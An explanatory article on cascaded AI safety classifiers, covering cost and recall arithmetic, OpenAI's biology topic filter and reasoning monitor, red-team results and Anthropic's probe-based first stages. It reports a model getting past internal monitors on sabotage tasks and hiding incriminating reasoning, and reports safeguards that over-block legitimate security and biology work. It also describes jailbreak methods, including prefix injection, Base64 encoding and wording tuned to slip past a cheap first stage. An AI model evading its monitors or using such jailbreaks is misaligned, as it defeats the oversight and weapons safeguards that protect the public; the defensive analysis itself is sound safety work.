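# Cascaded AI Safeguards: Cheap Classifiers That Escalate to Capable Judges

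## What a cascaded safeguard is and why developers use one

A cascaded safeguard is a set of classifiers that a developer puts around an AI model and runs in order of how much compute they need, starting with the least. The first classifier reads everything that passes between users and the model. It sends anything that looks suspicious to a slower and more capable classifier, whose output determines whether the user receives the model's answer. A classifier here is any program that takes in a text and returns a score or a label such as "harmful", from a list of forbidden words to a large language model with a page of instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described safeguards of this kind for areas such as chemical and biological weapons, self-harm and cyber attacks.

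Developers use a cascade to save money. If cost didn't matter, a developer would have a classifier as capable as the guarded model read every exchange, meaning each user input together with the model's output. In a cascade, the capable classifier reads only a small share of exchanges, and the developer releases the rest based on the cheap classifier's score. Whether the savings are worth it depends on what the cheap classifier lets through. Developers already train their models to refuse, though, so the first question is why they want separate classifiers at all.

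### Why refusal training is not enough

Refusal training works well on plainly worded requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave 32 harmful prompts, unaltered, to two leading models of the time. GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. The researchers then wrapped the same prompts in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With one combination of simple tricks, GPT-4 answered 94% of the prompts and Claude answered 81%. For every prompt, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on each model.

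Those models are more than three years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Wei and colleagues also proposed two explanations, which have held up better. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, and an attacker can exploit conflicts between these aims. For example, an attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely! Here's". The model complies because the instruction is harmless in itself, and a refusal is then very unlikely to follow that opening.

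The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can handle some inputs that it hasn't learned to refuse. The paper's clearest example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns any text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 learned to follow instructions in Base64 from pretraining. It complied with 34% of the harmful prompts when both the request and the answer were in Base64.

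Newer models have had the same trouble. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and 4.4% succeeded once Anthropic had put classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. This was an automated test that Anthropic ran on its own system. In the public demonstration that followed, four participants got past all eight levels within a week. One of them used what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards across most harmful questions in a domain. Still, the drop from 86% to 4.4% is large enough to explain why developers use classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, starts from the same premise that current methods of training models to reject harmful queries are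 "not robust enough".

Developers can retrain a separate classifier without touching the model, which avoids the drawbacks of giving the model itself more safety training. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) lists those drawbacks at Anthropic: possible side effects on the model's ordinary performance, less freedom to fix a vulnerability quickly, and added complexity in an already complicated training process. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the source of Anthropic's figures, describes classifiers trained from a written list of permitted and restricted content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model turns the list into training examples, so when a new threat appears, the developer edits the list and retrains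 the classifier. The output classifier also produces a score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and can stop an answer partway through.

Developers also use layers so that one can catch what another misses. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for several layers of protection because they reduce dependence on any single one.

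A separate classifier probably avoids much of the first weakness that Wei and colleagues identified, because it has only one job and no training in pleasing the user that an attacker could exploit. It still has the second weakness, because it can only flag what it has some way of recognising.

### Safety–capability parity

Wei and colleagues concluded from this that "safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the underlying model," a principle they called safety–capability parity. A safeguard should be able to interpret whatever the model it guards can interpret, because otherwise an attacker can use an ability that the model has and the safeguard lacks. Wei and colleagues cite filtering by a less capable model as a violation of this principle, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a Base64 request or the Base64 answer.

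Wei and colleagues' data show how such a gap opens. They also ran the Base64 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which complied with only 3% of the harmful prompts. Another 91% of the outcomes were unclear, because the model could not decode the input. GPT-4 could, which made it vulnerable. If a developer had used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a cheap filter in front of GPT-4, GPT-4 could have followed harmful instructions that the filter was unable to read. Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow with scale, since a safeguard has to cover each new ability of a larger model.

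This argument rests on one very good example and should be given only as much weight as one example can support. The experiments measured refusals by the models themselves, so applying the results to external filters is an inference. In the body of the paper, Wei and colleagues say only that parity "may be necessary".

Two later observations soften this point. The first is that a classifier can find a message suspicious without decoding it. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the code might contain. This works but causes false alarms, since programmers paste encoded strings into chat windows for good reasons. It also helps explain why Anthropic's 2025 classifiers did so well even though they were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Sonnet they guarded.

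The other is that narrow training can make up for size. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that a 20-billion-parameter open model, which OpenAI trained for content classification, scores 82.9% on the company's 2022 moderation test set, against 79.8% for the much more general gpt-5-thinking. (The measure is F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct.) On ToxicChat, a second test set, gpt-5-thinking leads by 81.0% to 79.9%. So size matters little on ordinary moderation. But both test sets are fixed collections of text, and nobody wrote them to exploit something that a 20-billion-parameter model fails to grasp. Average scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a small model would match a large one on the worst input an attacker can find.

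### What a capable reader costs

Monitors as capable as the models they guard are expensive to run, which is why developers don't simply use them. Even a weaker monitor adds substantial cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, and Sharma and colleagues report 23.7% for their full system, which also uses a monitor weaker than the model it guards. Kramár and colleagues say a monitor of comparable capability could double the cost of running the model, as one would expect when a second model of the same size has to process the same text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* gives a different measure that also suggests a high cost, reporting that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches.

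When a capable judge reads every conversation, nearly all of the money spent on it goes to reading harmless ones, because harmful requests are a tiny part of real traffic. Checking a question about tax forms costs as much as checking one about nerve agents. A cascade is meant to reduce this spending by having a cheap classifier screen the traffic and send only suspicious conversations to the judge.

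### One-sided and two-sided cascades

The first stage of a cascade is a cheap classifier that scores every exchange. Exchanges that score above the escalation threshold go to the second stage, or judge, which is an expensive classifier.

The one-sided form uses only this threshold. An exchange that scores below it passes with no further check, and one that scores above it goes to the judge for the final decision. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built their cascades this way, as did Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's later production system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also explains why a weak classifier is good enough for the first stage. A first-stage flag only sends the exchange to the judge, so a false alarm uses some extra computation and at worst delays the user briefly. The developer can therefore set the threshold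 low and let the first stage flag far more traffic than would be acceptable from a classifier that refused people directly.

The two-sided form adds a second, higher threshold. The system allows inputs that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the higher one, and sends only those in between to the judge. Kramár and colleagues use this rule for Gemini prompts, on the assumption that the classifier is reliable when its score is extreme but less so in between. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) applies the same logic in three stages. A pattern-matching filter, a small classifier on an ordinary processor and a larger model on a graphics processor share an interface with three verdicts: block, allow and escalate.

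A one-sided cascade escalates whatever looks dangerous, while a two-sided cascade escalates whatever looks uncertain. Neither rule quite picks out the cases where the judge would improve on the first stage, because the judge can be wrong about hard cases too. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) train an extra small classifier to predict how much the judge's score would improve on the first stage's. They report that escalating by this prediction beats escalating by uncertainty over much of the range of budgets they tried.

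The upper threshold lets the first classifier refuse users by mistake without a judge to correct it. A one-sided cascade refuses an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, whereas in a two-sided cascade a high enough score from the first classifier is sufficient. On normal traffic, the upper threshold only modestly reduces the number of calls to the judge, because so few exchanges score that high.

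### The arithmetic

Let c1 be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange and c2 the cost of running the judge on one. Let f be the escalation rate, the share of all traffic that reaches the judge. The average cost per exchange is then

cost = c1 + f × c2

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula and measure f only on harmless examples, because they assume harmful ones are too rare to affect total compute. If the judge uses 100 times as much compute as the first stage (c1 = 1, c2 = 100) and the first stage escalates 5% of traffic, the cascade uses 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units of compute per input, compared with 100 for running the judge on all traffic.

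The judge still accounts for five of those six units. A developer who wants to save more should escalate less, because even a first stage that used no compute would save only one unit. If the judge uses only four times as much compute as the first stage, the total is 1.2 units and the first stage accounts for 1 of them, so the developer should look for a lighter first stage instead. This is the appeal of an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes anyway as it processes a text. The probe therefore adds almost no compute, and it draws on the guarded model's own representation of the text rather than on a weaker model's.

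On the safety side the main quantity is recall, the share of harmful exchanges that a safeguard catches. The miss rate is the share it does not catch. A one-sided cascade catches a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it, so

recall = first-stage recall × judge's recall on what the first stage escalates

If the first stage has a recall of 0.95 and the judge has a recall of 0.90 on the exchanges that reach it, the cascade's recall is 0.855. Out of 100 harmful exchanges, the first stage misses 5 on average, and the judge clears 9.5 of the 95 it receives. Even a perfect judge would only raise the cascade's recall to 0.95.

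How much of the 14.5% miss rate is due to the cascade depends on what the judge would have done with the 5 exchanges it never received. If it would have caught all of them, the judge alone would have reached a recall of 0.905, and the cascade lowered recall by five points. The loss shrinks to zero if the judge would have missed them all too. The parity argument implies that for deliberate attacks the loss should be near the top of this range, because an exchange that the first stage passes because it can't make sense of it is the kind a more capable judge would have caught.

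In a cascade, parity therefore holds only for the exchanges that the classifier escalates. In the example, the capable judge reads 5% of exchanges, and for the other 95% the safeguard is only as good as the first-stage classifier. Lowering the threshold sends more exchanges to the judge, which raises the cost. A first-stage recall of 0.95 is an average over a test set, and recall for attacks that use a particular disguise may be close to zero.

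In a two-sided cascade, the first stage blocks some harmful exchanges without sending them to the judge. Overall recall is therefore the share it blocks plus the share it escalates times the judge's recall on those. Suppose the first stage flags 95 of 100 harmful exchanges, and the judge would catch 90% of them if it reviewed them all, for an overall recall of 0.855. If the first stage instead blocks 40 outright and escalates 55, and the judge still catches 90% of the 55, recall rises to 0.895. But if the 40 are blatant cases that the judge would have caught anyway, its 9.5 expected misses are all among the 55, and recall stays at 0.855. The upper threshold improves recall only if the judge would have cleared some of the harmful exchanges that the first stage blocks.

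Multiplication lowers recall, but it lowers the false positive rate as well, and far more usefully. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that a safeguard flags. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and that the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives. Out of a million exchanges, the one-sided cascade then gives this:

| | All traffic | Sent to the judge | Flagged by the judge |
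| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 85.5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 49,995 | about 500 |

The overall false positive rate is 5% × 1%, or 0.05%. Precision, the share of flagged exchanges that belong to the target class, is about 0.2% after the first stage and about 15% after the judge. The first classifier would be useless as a safeguard on its own, since it would refuse more than 500 harmless users for every harmful one. It works quite well as a first stage because the judge clears 99% of the harmless exchanges it flags. Even after the judge, most refusals go to harmless users, as is usual when the target class is this rare.

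### Where the idea comes from

Cascades are much older than language models. Kramár and colleagues trace theirs to *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001), a paper on finding faces in photographs. A face detector of that type has to examine every position and size in an image where a face might be. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, also by Viola and Jones, reports that a typical image has about 50,000 of these small windows, of which at most a few dozen contain a face. As with chat traffic, almost every input is a negative, and a good classifier is too slow to run on all of them.

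Their first stage checked two simple patterns of light and dark, such as whether the eyes were darker than the cheeks below them, and took about 60 processor instructions. They lowered its threshold until it passed every face in a validation set, but it then also passed 40% of the windows without a face. That made it too inaccurate to detect faces on its own, but it ruled out the other 60% with very little computation. The full cascade had 38 stages and over 6,000 features, and on a difficult test set it evaluated an average of 10 features per window. It processed 15 images a second on a desktop computer of the time.

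In a longer journal version, Viola and Jones gave the rule behind the arithmetic above. A cascade's detection rate (its recall) is the product of its stages' detection rates, and its false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces together keep about 90% of the faces and about 6 in a million of the non-faces. For two stages, their formula for expected work is c1 + f × c2. They also compared a single classifier of 200 features with a cascade of ten classifiers of 20 features each. Accuracy was about the same, and the cascade ran nearly ten times faster.

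The rule holds only if each stage's rates are measured on the examples that reach it. Those examples are harder than average because the earlier stages have removed the easy ones. A developer who measures a judge's recall on ordinary traffic and multiplies it by the first stage's recall may therefore get the wrong recall for the whole cascade.

The larger difference from face detection is that people can adapt a jailbreak to evade the classifier. Viola and Jones could claim statistical guarantees that the regions they discarded were unlikely to contain a face, because faces in new photographs will look much like those in the validation set, and people don't alter their faces to evade the detector. A person writing a jailbreak can try different wordings until one scores low on the first stage, and the 0.95 from the test set then no longer applies to what that person sends.

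## OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a cascade against biological weapons. The first stage sorts text by subject, and a slower reasoning model checks any text that concerns biology. Because the first stage doesn't look for harm, making a harmful request sound innocent doesn't help much in getting past it. The cascade came with the July 2025 launch of ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as its first model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so, and it switched on the safeguards as a precaution.

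### How the two stages work

A fast classifier first labels content as related to biology or not. Content labeled as biology-related goes to a monitor, which is a reasoning model (a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers). The monitor places the agent's response in a taxonomy of biological threats, and the category determines whether the user may see the response.

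The taxonomy has three main categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders. "High risk dual use biology" covers meaningful help with designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, when that help could serve a vaccine project as well as a weapon. "Low risk dual use biology" covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work. The monitor has to distinguish this last category from the two more dangerous ones, often within a single subject.

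At each turn of a conversation, the cascade scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final output. Tool calls matter because an agent can take a harmful step by running code or searching the web without any sign of it in the final answer. OpenAI concedes that users could briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the model's reasoning, or in the record of the agent's actions, even when the monitor goes on to block the answer. The company expects such glimpses to contain too little detail to do much harm.

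The cascade is one of several safeguards. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The cascade has to catch the unsafe responses that this training doesn't prevent. When tested without the cascade, the agent responded safely to 87.9% of hard prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who attacked the system to find its weaknesses. It responded safely to 96.9% of a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling production traffic.

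Automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats search past conversations for users to ban, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police. A rapid remediation team collects new jailbreaks from a bug bounty, social media and production traffic, checks that they work, and patches the safeguards.

These layers make a single miss less serious. OpenAI assumes in its threat model that someone building a biological weapon would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which gives the monitor and the reviewers many chances to catch them. Those repeated chances are reassuring only if the misses are fairly independent. If the cascade missed 20% of harmful exchanges at random, five in a row would get through about 0.03% of the time. But an attacker who gets through once with a universal jailbreak will probably get through the next four times too. OpenAI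 recognises this and describes preventing universal jailbreaks as the core focus of its work.

### What the published tests measured

OpenAI tested each stage separately:

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic filter | Separate biology from other conversations | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate weaponization and high-risk dual-use content from other biology, on hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

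For the topic filter, OpenAI used prompts and outputs representative of production traffic, with synthetic labels for biology and non-biology. It then picked an escalation threshold that gave a recall of at least 0.95, so the recall of 0.960 reflects that choice more than the quality of the classifier. The precision at that threshold is more informative. About one in four escalated items had nothing to do with biology, and escalating them wastes some compute but doesn't cause any refusals.

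The reasoning monitor's test was deliberately hard. It included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example and cross-checked their labels.

The recall of a one-sided cascade is the filter's recall on harmful content multiplied by the monitor's recall on the harmful content that the filter escalates. OpenAI measured neither, so multiplying the two reported recalls (0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.80) does not establish that the cascade misses one harmful response in five.

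The filter's 0.960 is its recall on biology in general, nearly all of which is presumably harmless. Its recall on harmful content could be higher or lower, because a blunt question about a dangerous pathogen may be easier to recognise as biology than the average item, and a disguised one may be harder. The monitor's 0.838 is its recall on examples that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The old jailbreaks in that test are all ones that the earlier monitor would have missed, so that part measures how well OpenAI fixed known weaknesses. The monitor's recall is probably better than 0.838 on ordinary harmful requests, but it could be far worse against a new attack tuned to the current monitor.

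The monitor's precision is just as hard to carry over to real traffic. If a share h of the test items is harmful, then

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × h / (1 − h)

OpenAI doesn't report h, the share of items that were harmful. If h was half, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless items; if h was a tenth, it wrongly flagged about 5% of them. Many of those items were borderline by design, so the rate for a student's homework question should be much lower. OpenAI says it optimised both stages for high recall and accepts that they will sometimes block safe uses.

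### Why the first stage looks for a topic

A small model can recognise biology from the vocabulary alone, but detecting harm requires assessing whether a protocol would work and whether an answer adds useful information beyond what a textbook offers. Even OpenAI's reasoning monitor, which has a detailed taxonomy, misclassifies a fair number of the hard cases.

Many disguises also leave the topic recognizable. A request for dangerous laboratory instructions is still about biology if the user presents it as fiction or as vaccine research. A topic filter fails when the text hides the topic itself, as an encoded message or agreed code words can. This is another instance of the parity problem, though scanning the output makes the attack harder because the attacker has to disguise the answer as well as the question.

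The drawback is that a topic filter escalates harmless biology by design. If biology makes up a share b of all traffic, the escalation rate is b × recall / precision. With OpenAI's figures, this is b × 0.960 / 0.737, or about 1.3b. If, for illustration, 2% of traffic concerned biology, the filter would send 2.6% of all traffic to the monitor. A filter with perfect precision and the same recall would still send 1.9%. Better engineering can't lower the rate much below that, whereas a filter that detected harm could in principle escalate almost nothing.

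Harmless biology questions come mostly from students, doctors and researchers, so they bear nearly all of the monitor's mistakes. A false positive rate averaged over all users understates the effect on them. If the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless exchanges that reach it, the average over all traffic is about 0.03%, but a virologist who sends 100 biology questions a week would lose about one answer every week. OpenAI's remedy is a trusted access programme, which gives vetted customers in areas such as biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers to dual-use questions while the safeguards continue to block weaponization.

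Topic filtering suits cybersecurity less well because people often use AI models for programming, and ordinary programming involves many security matters, such as login forms, file permissions, network requests, memory errors and outdated libraries. With the same illustrative costs as before (1 unit for the first stage, 100 for the judge), the average cost is 3 units if a perfect filter covers a topic that makes up 2% of traffic. If the topic makes up 30% of traffic, as security might for a coding agent, the average rises to 31 units and much of the saving is lost.

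Narrowing the topic from security in general to, for example, writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) would make the first stage's task harder, because it would have to distinguish an exploit from a test that a programmer writes to confirm a bug. Anthropic's later system avoids this difficulty because its first stage screens for jailbreak attempts instead of topics.

### The limits of the judge

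A topic filter leaves every hard decision to the judge, so the system depends heavily on how good and how fast the judge is. OpenAI has published more about this for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that reason from any written policy a developer supplies, and for Safety Reasoner, its internal model for similar work. The hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. Safety Reasoner got 52.2% right, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and gpt-5-thinking 43.2%.

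These scores understate accuracy on individual labels because the test requires every label to be right. If there were, say, five independent labels, a model that got each one right 88% of the time would get all five right about 53% of the time. The scores are also a poor measure of miss rates, since an error can be a false alarm under a policy unrelated to the danger in question. They do show that a reasoning model is still quite fallible even when given the policy.

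One of the two limitations OpenAI names for gpt-oss-safeguard is that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform it. OpenAI suggests that developers consider training such a classifier for more complex risks. This complicates the usual picture of a cascade, in which the stage that uses more compute is the better one. A reasoning judge's advantage is flexibility, since a developer can change its policy by editing a document. For a risk with a stable definition and plenty of labels, a dedicated classifier might be more accurate and use less compute. Labels for biological weapons risks are probably scarce, because experts have to write them.

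The other limitation is that gpt-oss-safeguard can take a lot of time and compute, which makes it hard to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI has the same problem with Safety Reasoner and handles it partly by running smaller, faster classifiers first. In some circumstances, OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene if the content is found to be unsafe. This is reasonable for content that causes harm slowly or through repetition, but not for a weapons protocol, which the user may have copied before Safety Reasoner finishes.

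### GPT-5 and the red-team results

OpenAI reused the cascade three weeks later. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the same two stages running on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, the versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering. Because the classifiers were the same models, OpenAI ran no new tests on them and reprinted the figures it had reported for the agent.

Reusing the figures is defensible, since the classifiers read text and biology looks much the same whichever model wrote it. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a safe, high-level answer to many risky questions that earlier models would have refused outright. The monitor therefore probably sees more borderline answers, which were difficult to classify in OpenAI's own test.

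GPT-5 was also the first model with High biological capability that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface that lets other companies build products on a model. For API requests, OpenAI may withhold output from a flagged user until the monitor clears it, or run the monitor while the model is writing and cut the answer off. It may also ban the end user. OpenAI asks developers to attach an identifier for the end user to each request, and it may revoke the access of a developer who sees repeated harmful requests and declines to add these identifiers.

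The red-team results are better evidence about attacks than the fixed test sets are. In one campaign, 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours attacking gpt-5-thinking through the API and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Only three produced specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development, and OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three. In another campaign, participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, found that the monitor would have blocked 58, and judged the other two harmless.

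That is much better than a recall of 0.838, probably because these attackers were mainly trying to get past the model's refusals. "Would have blocked" suggests that the monitor wasn't blocking them when they found the jailbreak, so they had no reason to design around it. Testers who knew more about the monitor did better against it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had access to the monitor's design, its policy and its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before a verdict). It found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI was patching it when the card came out, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered enough flags to get banned. OpenAI says the institute had previously found seven universal attacks against ChatGPT agent and earlier prototypes over four rounds of testing and patching.

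FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 80 hours testing GPT-5 and found no attack that evaded all the layers and still produced high-quality output. It did find a possible route past the monitor, but this badly degraded the answers. In its earlier test of ChatGPT agent, FAR.AI had warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which made this monitoring a potential single point of failure. When an attack got past the whole cascade, the published accounts don't specify whether the topic filter failed to escalate it or the monitor cleared it, which would be the most useful thing to know for judging a cascade.

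### From biology to cybersecurity

OpenAI kept the same general approach through 2025. In December, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5. Extending the approach to cybersecurity was harder. OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in that domain in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added another kind of low-compute classifier. According to the system card for that family, activation classifiers focused on sensitive domains monitor the Sol and Terra models and can intervene. These activation probes could catch encoded requests that a small topic filter misses, because if the model can decode a request, its activations may show what the request is about.

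GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026 as the first OpenAI model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that build on those of GPT-5.6 Sol and combine refusals, system-level monitors and offline detection. The safeguards for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity share important design elements. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. This matters because two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

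Some of Astra's safeguards can't start from the topic of a message. OpenAI notes in its cybersecurity threat model that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful whole. It therefore uses an account's history, as well as the content of single messages, to decide when to check more closely. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI gives its monitors more context and switches Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use security work Astra normally allows.

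OpenAI also added a monitor for misalignment, meaning harmful actions that the model takes without a user asking for them. It inspects Astra's chains of thought and actions in real time and covers all use of the model with tools, at what OpenAI calls "significant compute cost". Putting a topic filter in front of this monitor would be little use, because a model can exceed its authority during any kind of task.

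Monitoring the model's reasoning has become less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI ran these tests to study misbehaviour by the model, so they don't measure how well the biology monitor catches malicious users. Still, the results make FAR.AI's warning about a single point of failure look more serious than it did in 2025.

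The newest independent evidence concerns GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compares versions of the model with and without its system-level biological classifiers. Without the classifiers, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Earlier models had refused under the same condition, so OpenAI had apparently weakened the model's own training by accident. Every version with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

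This is probably the clearest evidence that the classifiers work, since they seem to have compensated for a failure in the layer beneath them. It confirms that OpenAI still runs a separate classifier layer for biology, but it doesn't show whether a topic filter still determines what is sent to the more compute-intensive classifier.

### How often the safeguards block legitimate work

OpenAI provides much less evidence on needless refusals and blocks than on attacks. For biology, the red-teamers who tested ChatGPT agent reported 25 cases in which it seemed needlessly conservative, though the model's own training could have caused some of them. For Astra, OpenAI reports that the model avoided unnecessary refusals on 97.8% of benign biology prompts, slightly down from 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own responses and exclude any blocks by the monitors.

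In cybersecurity, the safeguards appear to cause substantial friction for benign users. OpenAI says that those on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. A better monitor could produce that increase, but so could a stricter threshold that catches many more innocent programmers, and OpenAI acknowledges the friction. In response, it added a button in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, that lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model. This is a sensible way to handle a false positive, since the user gets an answer without access to the most dangerous capabilities.

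Before Astra's launch, OpenAI vice-president Amelia Glaese said that the extra security measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. In tests, Daybreak Blue, a form of access for security defenders, raised completion of tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which implies that the standard safeguards had been stopping some of this defensive work.

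OpenAI tightened the limits again with GPT-6.2. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company admits that the new restrictions hold back some legitimate vulnerability research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra on permitted cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra is still better at exploiting browser flaws in OpenAI's own tests, according to the article.

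## Anthropic's 2025 study of cheap first stages

A first stage that looks for harm has a harder task than OpenAI's topic filter. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways to build one that detects requests about biological weapons. They put different cheap detectors in front of the same second stage, an expensive classifier fine-tuned from the largest model in the study. They published the study in June 2025 on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which the company uses for research notes and early findings that it doesn't think warrant a full publication.

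All the detectors in the study classify only prompts, not the model's answers. A prompt classifier processes the same text as the guarded model, so it can reuse computation the model has to do anyway. Prompts also make up the vast majority of the system's tokens, so saving computation on them is more urgent.

### The candidates and their costs

Three of the candidates are linear probes. A linear probe takes the activations at one layer of the guarded model, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The three probes differ in how they get from many tokens to one score.

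The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens in the prompt and scores the average. This works badly on long prompts, because 20 dangerous tokens in a prompt of 2,000 make up only 1% of the average.

The moving-average probe (EMA probe, for exponential moving average) has the same training but scores every token separately. It then smooths the scores from left to right:

EMA(t) = 0.5 × score(t) + 0.5 × EMA(t − 1)

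The final score is the highest value this average reaches in the prompt. If four dangerous tokens in a row each score 1 and everything before them scored 0, the average rises through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 to about 0.94, however long the prompt is. A single stray token raises it only to 0.5. The drawback is presumably that a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a run of high scores by chance.

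To use the suffix probe, the developer appends a question to the prompt, asking the guarded model whether the conversation contains information that enables biological harm and warning that fiction or code words may disguise it. The probe then uses only the activations at the last token, which should contain the information the model needs to answer.

Another candidate retrains a copy of the guarded model's last layer. The prompt and the same suffix run through the model as usual until that layer, where the retrained copy completes the suffix with "harmful" or "not". The original layer is unchanged, so the classifier can't affect the model's ordinary answers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried retraining the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear improvement over retraining one.

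They compared all of these with the conventional choice, a smaller language model trained as a classifier, in four sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, labelled XS, S, M and L. The guarded model is the family's XL model, and the fixed second stage is a fine-tuned version of it.

| First stage | Illustrative cost, as % of the guarded model's compute | Performance when used alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
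| Mean probe | 0.1 | Worse than XS |
| EMA probe | 0.1 | Between S and M |
| XS model | 0.6 | |
| S model | 2 | |
| Suffix probe | 3 | Between S and M |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | About equal to L |
| M model | 9 | |
| L model | 25 | |

Anthropic withheld the actual compute figures for commercial reasons, since they depend on confidential details of the model's architecture. The published figures for the retrained layer and for the mean and EMA probes are therefore illustrative. An error in the EMA probe's figure would have little effect. If the probe used 1% of the guarded model's compute, ten times the stated figure, a cascade that escalates 5% of prompts would use about 6% instead of 5.1%. An error would matter more for the retrained layer, which uses a large part of a tight compute budget before the judge processes anything.

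The suffix can also delay the start of an answer because the guarded model has to process extra text for the suffix probe and the retrained layer, whereas a small separate classifier can run in parallel.

### Training and test data

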